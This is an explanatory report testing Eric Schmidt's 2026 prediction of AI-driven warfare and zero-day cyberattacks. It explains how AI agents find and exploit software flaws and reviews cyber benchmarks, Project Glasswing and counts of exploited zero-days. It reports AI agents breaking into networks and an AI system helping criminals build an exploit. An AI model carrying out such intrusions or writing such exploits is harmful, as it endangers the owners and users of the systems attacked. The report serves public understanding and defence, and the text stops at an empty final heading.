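# Eric Schmidt's Munich prediction: algorithmic warfare, zero-day cyberattacks and training data from Ukraine

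## What Schmidt said in Munich, and who was speaking

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since become a prominent advocate of artificial intelligence in war. On 12 February 2026 he told an audience in Munich that "algorithmic warfare is the future". The term covers war in which software finds targets, guides weapons and proposes plans, with people supervising to varying degrees. Schmidt also argued that whoever can write code can write attacks, so "you're going to have an enormous number of Zero-Day cyberattacks". A zero-day is, roughly, a mistake in software that attackers use before the maker has released a fix. He said the lessons for military AI were already emerging from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

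### The argument

Schmidt began by predicting that every successful war will have AI "as a strategic base and as its targeting base". Targeting means finding things to hit. For strategy, he wanted a computer to give generals a battle plan and show, over repeated trial runs, that the plan would win.

Such systems have to learn from examples, and wars supply few of them ("thank goodness", Schmidt added). He said a system would need to know how to identify targets, what the enemy does and how the enemy responds. All of these, he said, "are playing out right now between Russia and Ukraine".

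The cyber claim rests on a single sentence: "If you can write code, you can also write cyberattacks." But writing a program on request, finding a mistake in somebody else's program, and using that mistake to break in are different skills. Schmidt offered no evidence that machines that are good at the first will be good at the other two.

Schmidt also said that tanks, big ships and fighter jets will all get automated equivalents, and that cheap drones already work well in swarms. He called the servers that run military AI legitimate targets and said they need physical protection, reliable power and protection against tampering with the models. He recalled taking the Pentagon's side when Google dropped Project Maven, a military AI programme. He suggested that algorithmic warfare should be its own deterrent because nobody can predict what the other side's algorithms will do. He also wanted 90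 gigawatts of additional power for American data centres, the output of about sixty large nuclear plants.

### Headline and quotations

The only detailed account of the speech appears to be The Sociable's *Algorithmic warfare is the future, will lead to enormous number of cyberattacks* (2026), which the site's editor, Tim Hinchliffe, published the same day. The headline is in quotation marks, but Schmidt did not say that sentence. He said "Algorithmic warfare is the future," and Hinchliffe added "will lead to," which presents two remarks as cause and effect.

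In the full quotation, Schmidt expected the zero-days to be "coming out of this because of this innovation cycle". "This" could refer to the war in Ukraine or to the general advance of machines that write code. The second reading fits better because the sentence opens with writing code, and on that reading the prediction does not depend on war. A peacetime crime wave by people using AI coding tools would fulfil it too. Hinchliffe also displayed a shortened version of the quotation, without the words about the innovation cycle.

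The remark about data is cut in a similar way. The shortened version goes straight from the need for "lots of training data" to "All of these are playing out right now", so "these" seems to mean the data. In the longer version, "these" are the questions about targets and enemy behaviour. The statement that people are studying the war and collecting data from it to plan future wars is Hinchliffe's summary. That may well be what Schmidt meant, but those questions can come up every day in a war without anyone recording the answers in a form a machine can learn from. Each question also requires different records. A system can learn to recognise a tank from thousands of labelled pictures, but to learn how an enemy brigade reacts to an attack, it needs a history of decisions and their results.

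Hinchliffe, who reported these quotations, writes with an evident slant. His biography on The Sociable lists "unelected globalists" among the people whose policies he covers, and he set Schmidt's remarks beside the World Economic Forum's old warnings of a "cyber pandemic". The slant affects his framing more than his transcription, and one part of his account has independent support. Table.Media's *MSC Innovation Night* (2026), a German news item of 13 February, reports that Schmidt urged Europe to put more money into AI. This is consistent with Hinchliffe's report that Schmidt called Europe's lack of scale, data centres and financing a tragedy.

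The Table.Media item also helps to place the speech. Hinchliffe located it at the Munich Security Conference, the yearly meeting of political leaders, ministers and generals, but the main conference opened only on 13 February, according to The Next Web's *Munich 2026* (2026). Schmidt almost certainly spoke at Innovation Night, a side event on the eve of the conference, and not on the main stage. The Cyber Innovation Hub, the German armed forces' unit for working with start-ups, organises Innovation Night with the conference and broadcasts it live. The previous year's edition ran for two hours on a Thursday evening, according to the Munich Security Conference's *MSC Innovation Night 2025* page, and 12 February 2026 was a Thursday. The quotations above rest on Hinchliffe's transcription alone, but they can be checked against a recording of the evening, which is linked from Bundeswehr University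 Munich's *Networking, promoting, researching* (2026).

### Google, Washington and Ukraine

When Schmidt took over Google in 2001, it had a few hundred employees and was barely making money. He stepped away from its parent company, Alphabet, in 2017, which by then was also building self-driving cars and quantum computers. In *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine*, Knight (2023) wrote that Schmidt was perhaps uniquely well placed to understand what the Pentagon needs, and that his ties to industry raised questions.

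Schmidt has also done a good deal of public service. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in AI and national security, grew out of the commission. Schmidt co-founded it in 2021, chairs it and provides much of its money. Goldman (2025) described its exhibition in Washington, where uniformed Army officers mixed with technology executives while drones buzzed overhead. Schmidt's interest in deterrence owes something to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Their joint work includes *Genesis* (2024), a book on AI listed in the World Economic Forum's *Eric Schmidt* biography.

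Schmidt's drone business became public gradually. In October 2024 he told a conference in Saudi Arabia that the US Army should replace its "useless" tanks with drones, since a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank. The Kyiv Independent's *Ex-Google CEO urges US to buy drones instead of 'useless' tanks* reported the remark and cited *Forbes* reporting that he was quietly building a drone start-up, White Stork, in the United States and Ukraine. UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones* reproduces the internet records *Forbes* used to trace the connections: a company named Swift Beat had registered a website whose support address belonged to White Stork, and Swift Beat's street address matched that of the Schmidt family's foundation.

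Swift Beat now trades as Perennial Autonomy. It makes the Merops, a drone that hunts other drones, and the Hornet, an attack drone that costs $10,000 to $11,000, according to The Insider's *General AI*. Both are past the prototype stage. Scroll.media's *Eric Schmidt Builds Drone Interceptor That Most Often Shoots Down Shaheds* reported, citing the Ukrainian press, that by July 2025 Schmidt's team had built the interceptor Ukraine used most often against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers.

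All this gives Schmidt knowledge that few commentators have. In 2026 he told Gardels in *AI & Drones*, an interview for the magazine *Noema*, that many trips to Ukraine over four years had changed his mind about almost everything he thought he knew about how wars are fought. To his credit as an advocate, he volunteered a concrete example in a talk whose transcript the Milken Institute (2025) published. He had once expected a drone that could seek and hit a target by itself to be enough. "It isn't," he said. Operators want to see what they are doing, and over long distances the target moves, so the radio link matters far more than he had understood.

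Schmidt also has a great deal to gain. He told the Munich audience that armies would buy unmanned vehicles instead of tanks, and he sells in that market. He has an interest in the claim about data too. In March 2026, a month after the speech, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the ministry was giving corporate partners real battlefield data to train their AI models. The Insider noted that this lets Schmidt's company improve its products faster. He is therefore in a good position to know whether the data is useful, but he also profits if governments believe that it is. *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here*, in The New Republic, describes him as "in town for the drones" when its reporter saw him in a Kyiv nightclub the day after *Time* ran his op-ed in praise of drones.

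The Ukrainian experience doesn't bear on how many software flaws attackers will find. Schmidt spoke on that subject as the former head of a very large software company, and his prediction has to be judged on other evidence.

### The Financial Times column

Schmidt published a column on Ukraine the same week, probably *Ukraine's no man's land is the future of war* (Financial Times, 13 February 2026). *Ex-Google Head Voices Future Forecasts After Visit To Ukraine*, from the Belarusian news site Charter 97, summarizes the column. The summary has plainly passed through another language (it calls the Special Competitive Studies Project a "Special Project on Competitive Intelligence"), so its substance is more reliable than its wording.

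Schmidt described a front on which drones destroy almost anything that moves. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Its soldiers advanced in small groups, on foot or motorcycles, with roughly a one-in-three chance of being killed by a drone. Ukrainian officials put Russian losses at 30,000 to 35,000 killed or wounded a month, but Schmidt saw no level of losses at which Russia would give up, which undermines a Ukrainian strategy of attrition. Russia was also adapting, with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and plans to launch more than a thousand Shaheds a day during 2026.

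He expected both armies to pull their most valuable people back and leave the ground between them to machines. Drone swarms would come next, under remote control at first and increasingly with AI doing the targeting. Later, drones would fight each other with air-to-air missiles, and unmanned ground vehicles would go in ahead of people to take the first fire. Even after peace, the border might have a "drone wall", a belt of armed, automated drones several kilometres deep. He concluded that the West was not ready, and that the side that mastered autonomous systems and could build them in quantity would win.

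The column supports the military half of the Munich argument, but Charter 97's summary doesn't mention cyberattacks. In the Milken Institute transcript, from May 2025, Schmidt described surveillance drones that work with bomber drones, called the automation of that pairing the next phase of the war, and expected all of it to happen "this year". In February 2026 he was still describing increasingly automated swarms as the next phase. He seems to have been right about the direction but too early on the date, and the Munich forecast has no date at all. Golovan (2026), in *Πρώην CEO της Google*, summarised a later *Washington Post* article in which Schmidt wrote that he had left Ukraine more worried than at any time since the first days of the invasion.

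### From coding mistake to installed patch

Testing the cyber prediction requires a few terms that people often confuse. Suppose warehouses use a program called DockBook to let customers download invoices over the web. The customer's browser requests a file by name, and DockBook fetches it from the invoice folder. The programmer forgot to check whether the name includes the characters that mean "go up one folder". A name with those characters can make DockBook send files from outside the invoice folder, including a settings file that contains the administrator's password. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, because it lets someone make the program do what its owner did not intend. The flaw has been in the code since 2023, and nobody has noticed it.

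On 3 March an attacker learns of the flaw. To use it, he writes a short script, called an exploit, that requests the settings file, picks out the password, logs in as administrator and copies the customer records. On 10 March he runs it against a warehouse. DockBook's maker has no fix, and from this moment the flaw is a zero-day, named for the number of days the maker has had to fix it.

The warehouse notices the strange logins on 20 March and calls the maker, whose engineers add a few lines of code that reject any file name leading out of the folder. The maker releases this fix, called a patch, on 2 April. The flaw also gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry is called a CVE and is labelled with those letters, the year and a serial number.

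The flaw is now an n-day, where n is the number of days since disclosure, and the danger has grown for many customers. A patch protects only the machines that install it. The first warehouse installs it on 3 April and also changes its password, because the patch doesn't help if a password has already been stolen. A second warehouse puts the job off until June. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old and new versions of DockBook, see which lines changed and work out what the changes were meant to prevent. Another attacker does this and breaks into the second warehouse on 20 May.

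If a researcher or an AI system had found the mistake first and reported it privately, and the patch had come out before any attack, DockBook would have had a previously unknown flaw but no zero-day. Many people in the security industry also use "zero-day" loosely for that case, which makes it easy to mistake many repairs for many attacks.

### What would count as coming true

Schmidt gave no number and no deadline, so anyone testing the prediction has to supply both. "Zero-Day cyberattacks" could mean distinct flaws or individual break-ins. If it means distinct flaws, DockBook's flaw counts once, however many warehouses are attacked through it. If it means break-ins, one flaw in a popular product could produce thousands of attacks in a weekend. Distinct flaws are the better measure here, because Schmidt expected the flood to come from machines writing new attacks, not from people repeating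 old ones.

On that measure, the prediction comes true if the number of flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists rises to several times its earlier yearly level, and if investigators can trace a good part of the rise to AI. How big a rise counts as "enormous" is a matter of judgement, but a tenfold rise would qualify and a doubling hardly would. More break-ins like the one at the second warehouse would not count, however much damage they did, and neither would a surge of flaws that makers repaired before anyone attacked. A modest count by December 2026 would weaken the forecast without refuting it, because ten months is a short trial and nobody can count zero-days that no defender has noticed.

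The military half of the prediction is harder to test, because it refers to "every successful war" and people can decide afterwards which wars succeeded. Two narrower questions have answers: whether armies and their suppliers are training AI on records of the fighting in Ukraine, and whether the resulting systems choose targets or draft plans that commanders act on.

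## How AI that writes code finds unknown software flaws

Schmidt's claim that "If you can write code, you can also write cyberattacks" was about half true when he made it. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, could write software and was good at finding mistakes in other people's code. But it almost never succeeded when Anthropic tested whether it could turn such mistakes into working exploits on its own. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, could both find flaws and exploit them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

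### How an agent searches

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as open files and run programs, and chooses its own next step. According to the security company Contrast Security's summary of Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview ranks a program's files by how exposed they are to attackers, guesses where the flaws might be, runs the software to test each guess, and writes a report on the guesses that prove correct.

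Suppose an agent searches DockBook, the imaginary invoice program whose programmer forgot to check file names. The agent starts with the code that handles requests from outsiders, because they can reach any mistakes there. It finds that the lines that fetch an invoice open whatever file the customer names. That is safe only if the file is always inside the invoice folder. The agent looks for a check that guarantees this and finds none.

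So far the agent only has a guess, because another program might stand in front of DockBook and reject bad names, which would make the gap unreachable. To test the guess, the agent starts a private copy of DockBook, places a harmless test file outside the folder and checks whether DockBook returns it. If it does, the agent writes its report; otherwise, the agent revises or drops the guess.

Most of the work of finding an unknown flaw is ordinary programming. Someone fixing a bug also reads unfamiliar code, works out which assumption has failed and runs a test. A model that has learned to fix bugs has learned much of what it needs to find security flaws, and to that extent Schmidt was right.

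Fuzzing, the older automated method, requires no understanding of the program. A fuzzer feeds a program huge amounts of random or slightly altered input and watches for crashes. Because a crash is a real failure, fuzzers raise few false alarms, and they are very good at catching mistakes in how a program handles memory. But a fuzzer would probably miss DockBook's flaw, because DockBook reports success instead of crashing when it sends the wrong file. The fuzzer could not detect the error unless somebody had specified which files are secret.

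A human reviewer could spot the missing check in a minute, but only after opening the right file, and large programs have tens of thousands of files. Skilled reviewers are scarce and get tired, but anyone with the budget can run an agent over every file several times. This produces many plausible guesses, some of which pass the agent's own tests but turn out to be wrong.

### From a flaw to a working attack

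Suppose an agent finds a place where a web browser writes data past the end of a block of memory. That is certainly a mistake, but showing that it is exploitable requires showing that an outsider can control what the browser writes there, which often isn't possible. Building a reliable attack is harder still, because it has to work on other people's computers with all their defences switched on, and it usually has to combine several flaws.

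A finished exploit for an unknown browser flaw can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. At those prices, 271 finished exploits would be worth at least tens of millions of dollars, but a list of 271 flaws is worth far less because most of the work of an attack still has to be done.

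Researchers built two tests in spring 2026 to measure that remaining work. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the path from a browser flaw to a full attack into 16 stages and keeps every normal defence switched on. Public models stalled partway, but a non-public research model reached the last stage, running code of its own choosing, on 18 of 41 flaws. *ExploitGym* (2026) likewise gives the model a known flaw and asks for a working attack, and a second AI checks that the attack uses that flaw and not an easier one nearby. Because both tests supply the flaw, a high score is little evidence that a model can find one.

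Anthropic said it worked with the researchers on both tests because no public exploit test had been hard enough for Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had looked similar on easier tests partly because both scored close to the maximum. Their scores differed more on the harder tests, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

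The same pattern appears in Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of its new models. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 far above Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, and only modestly above Mythos Preview. The security company FireCompass quotes ExploitBench scores of 78% for Mythos 5, 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. All three models write code, so we can't judge how well a model attacks from its coding ability alone. The later Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own cyber tests.

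A model tested on known flaws may have been trained on descriptions of them, because published warnings, exploits and patches end up in the text that models learn from. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, avoided this by using five environments that had never been public, including flaws that they had reported privately and that the makers had not yet fixed. Performance varied widely between systems and between types of flaw, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage.

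### Whole break-ins

An attack on a company involves more than one exploit, because the intruder has to move from machine to machine, and a careless setting can help as much as a coding mistake. The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, each testing one skill. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

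A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

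So the institute built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route planted by its designers. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute reported that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

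The result is limited because no security team was watching the simulated network, and Thesis9 notes that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

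Still, events since then have supported what Schmidt said. In ten months the best models went from finding flaws to building exploits and then to taking over a fairly well secured network, at least when nobody was defending it. The laboratories restrict these abilities by choice, and a rival laboratory could choose not to.

### More flaws in the catalogue

The public catalogue of software flaws is growing faster, as we would expect if AI makes flaws easier to find. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers and counts the flaws they use, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) on 30 September. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures, which are 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws.

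Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted more than 67,000 CVEs for the year by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. That projection already looks low, because VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, put the total at 93,450 by 9 November.

The timing makes AI a likely cause of the doubling, but the CVE catalogue does not show how much of the growth comes from AI. CVE records have no standard label for flaws that an AI found. Companies that run their software on their own servers often repair such flaws without requesting a CVE, so the public record understates AI's share. But the catalogue also grows when more organisations start issuing CVE numbers, and a few makers, among them Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of this year's entries. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws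 to AI by the middle of the year, a few per cent of the CVEs published in that half-year.

GTIG also found that half of the flaws AI probably discovered allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's machine from a distance. GTIG attributes the difference mostly to researchers pointing their agents at important systems, where the serious mistakes are. A team that searched the same systems by hand might well find a similar mix.

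GTIG rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low risk and 58% medium risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings. On these figures, AI-found flaws are less likely to be low risk but no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

Some of the flaws that AI finds are dangerous enough for attackers to use. An AI agent called Hacktron found one in BeyondTrust's remote support software, which technicians use to control other people's computers. The flaw let an outsider run commands without logging in. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) saw attackers using it within four days of its disclosure, which left BeyondTrust's customers little time to respond.

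### What happened to 23,000 findings

Project Glasswing shows most clearly what happens after flaws are found, because Anthropic publishes a record of the project's findings and a sceptical outsider keeps a separate count. Anthropic launched the project alongside Mythos Preview in April so that the makers of important software could search their own code before attackers had an equally good model. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

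The widely quoted figure of 23,000 flaws comes from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects and doesn't include the partners' findings. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. By its own estimate, Mythos Preview found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, then checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

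In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) traced 126 published CVEs to the project by late July, or one for every 183 findings. He found evidence that attackers had used one of the 126. The ratio of CVEs to findings is not a success rate, because that would mean Mythos Preview was wrong more than 99% of the time, and the firms that checked its work did not find that.

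Delay explains much of the gap. By custom, researchers keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Under this custom, a flaw that Mythos Preview found on 20 May could have stayed secret until 18 August, three weeks after Garrity published his count. Many findings waited longer because, before Anthropic reports a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check that no fix exists and write to the maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

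Duplicates lower the ratio of CVEs to findings in two ways. If the model reports one flaw twice, the findings go up by two and the CVEs by one at most. If another researcher reports a flaw first, that researcher usually gets the credit, and Anthropic gets no CVE for a valid finding. Delay makes this more common. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) listed 18 findings that the maintainers had already patched before Anthropic told them.

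The latest figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which Garrity published on 9 November.

| | Mid-2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, by Anthropic's count | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in its public ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| Published CVEs, by Garrity's count | 126 | 442 |
| CVEs that attackers are known to have used | 1 | 2 |
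| CVEs per 1,000 findings | 5.5 | 11.6 |

The yield has roughly doubled, as expected if delay was holding it down. The comparison is rough, though, because Garrity's count of 442 includes every CVE he could attribute to Anthropic, while his count of 126 covered only the findings from Glasswing.

Of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, 1,654 (22.5%) are duplicates, and Anthropic has withdrawn another 419. Garrity puts the duplicates at 4.4% because he divides by all 37,966 findings, including some 30,000 that no outsider can inspect. The ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September, while the total number of findings grew by almost 12,000. The count of fixes is almost certainly too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. In September its own dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202. But even a figure several times higher would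 be small compared with the backlog.

Anthropic doesn't dispute that people are the bottleneck. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic said on 8 October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort through the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings.

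Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on a vast number of devices. Of 34 Glasswing reports on curl that had been through a first analysis by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. The security firms confirmed a far higher share of the findings they checked, 90.6%. Part of the difference must come from the sample, since the firms checked only findings rated serious and curl is a single project. Part may also come from how people define a vulnerability. A tester can confirm that the code behaves incorrectly, and the maintainer can still answer that no outsider can reach that part of the program, or that the project never promised to protect against that problem.

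The model also overrates severity. Among the flaws for which the ledger had both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings in September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public-relations move and denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He may be right about finding flaws, because Anthropic scanned a thousand projects with a new model and a large budget, and anyone who searches that much more code will find more flaws. Mozilla's 271 flaws were over ten times what it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, but nobody has published how much effort went into each search. The evidence that Mythos Preview was special is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws.

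Despite his scorn, Garrity calls AI "an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities". The backlog matters more to Schmidt's prediction than the dispute over hype. It consists of previously unknown flaws, which become zero-days only if an attacker finds them before they are patched. Some of the duplicates show that separate searchers do find the same flaws.

### Flaws in the mathematics

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company had independently discovered, while testing unreleased models, that part of the internet's cryptography is weaker than people believed. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start.

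DockBook's programmer made a mistake, and the maker could correct it with a few lines of code. A cryptographic algorithm is a recipe for scrambling or signing data, and its security typically rests on the belief that some mathematical problem takes far too long to solve. If somebody finds a shortcut, every program that uses the algorithm is weaker than people thought, even if its programmers made no mistakes. Both ends of a connection have to use the same algorithm, so no maker can fix the problem alone, and everyone has to move to a different one.

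The US standards agency NIST has published replacements, called post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Both companies say the public faces no immediate threat, and they are keeping their methods secret.

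In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Anthropic researchers had used Mythos Preview to find two attacks that were better than those already known. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures. The other worked against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

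Checking such results can be harder than checking a software flaw. The HAWK attack was easy to check, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because it ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, and anyone could run the code and watch it recover the keys. The AES attack can't be checked by running it, because it only shortens a calculation that is still far too long to carry out. A computer-checked proof helps there, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means.

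Schmidt argued that AI that can write code can also write attacks, but these discoveries took mathematical skill, which he didn't mention. They leave defenders less time than the usual cycle of finding a flaw, releasing a patch and installing the update. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to the new encryption standards, after private warnings from the AI companies. It said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. A company that switches in 2027 will protect what it sends from then on, but any data an adversary recorded earlier will still be protected only by the old encryption.

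## How many zero-days attackers have used

Attackers exploited new software flaws at a faster rate in 2026 than in 2025, but the public counts don't show the "enormous number" of zero-days that Schmidt predicted. Google's figures show, at most, that zero-days have somewhat more than doubled, and the number may not have risen at all. The counts leave out every attack that defenders failed to notice, and attackers often use zero-days on equipment that nobody monitors.

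### The years before the speech

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Their employer, GTIG, counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, so the rise from 78 to 90 is ordinary. A tenfold rise from the 2025 total would mean about 900 in a year.

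AI models became much better at writing code between 2023 and 2025, but the number of zero-days attackers used did not rise correspondingly. This is some evidence against Schmidt's inference that models able to write code can also write attacks. It is weak evidence about later models such as Mythos Preview, which appeared only in April 2026.

GTIG could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to a user, including 15 to commercial surveillance vendors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These vendors sell spyware, much of it for breaking into phones, and 2025 was the first year in which GTIG attributed more zero-days to them than to traditional state espionage groups. Among states, China was linked to the most. Groups tied to it used at least 10, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023, and they favoured network equipment that is hard to monitor. Criminals used nine, compared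 with five in 2024 and ten in 2023.

All of these users can exploit zero-days without a war. In one of the criminal cases, attackers broke into companies' Oracle E-Business Suite, a program for running a business, as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. They later emailed executives saying they had stolen the companies' data.

Criminal and state hacking overlap, especially in Russia. The Record reported that hackers connected to the Russian crime group Evil Corp used the same zero-day as RomCom, a group that both spies and works for money. The 2026 case closest to military use is probably from August, when the security company Check Point reported that the North Korean group Lazarus was using a Windows zero-day against the defence sector, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The known users are mostly spies and extortionists, but more than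 half of the 2025 total has no known user, and an army that used a zero-day in combat would have good reason to hide it.

Charrier and colleagues also described how AI could raise the count. In 2025, spies linked to China broke into technology companies to steal intellectual property, possibly including source code. They could search any stolen code for new flaws to use against the companies' customers, and an AI agent would make that search much easier.

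### The exploit that Google caught in May

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes well-known criminal groups that had joined forces to break into many systems at once. While analysing their exploits, GTIG found a script that got past two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web. GTIG did not name the tool. Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password.

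The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which a programmer had written into the code. Suppose the tool skips the phone code for any request labelled as internal, because the programmer assumed that only the tool itself would use that label. An attacker who has stolen a password can then avoid the phone code by adding the label to his own request. A fuzzer would probably miss this, as it would DockBook's flaw, but a language model can detect the conflict between the rule and the exception by reading both.

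GTIG has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. It bases this on the style of the script, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, had a neat textbook layout and detailed help menus, and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. GTIG doesn't believe the model was Google's Gemini.

That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Someone could have found the flaw by hand or bought it, then asked a chatbot to turn the notes into a program, and the script would look much the same. GTIG says language models are good at spotting this type of flaw, which makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

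It is also unclear whether the criminals ever attacked anyone with it. The script only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password. GTIG alerted the tool's maker, which released a patch, and GTIG wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". The criminals also made errors in implementing the exploit, which probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). If no attack came before the patch, the flaw was not a zero-day by GTIG's definition and would not count toward the 2026 total.

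A breach that became public in the autumn supports Schmidt's prediction better, because the attack worked. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reported that an AI agent broke into DIVD, a Dutch institute that warns organisations about flaws in their systems. The agent used two zero-days in Zammad, a help-desk program, to take full control of a server within seconds. It then stole data and moved on to other services. The speed suggests that somebody prepared the exploits beforehand, but a person or a model could have found the flaws.

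*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system GTIG reported in November that worked without human help. The flaws it attacked already had patches, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), so they count as n-days rather than zero-days.

The May exploit and the Zammad breach together involved three flaws, whereas 60 to 100 zero-days a year is normal. More may follow, because state groups are also trying to find flaws with AI. GTIG saw one group tell Gemini to act as a security expert and search router software for flaws that an outsider could use without logging in. Others experimented with an add-on for Anthropic's Claude that draws on more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese website.

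### What Google has counted in 2026

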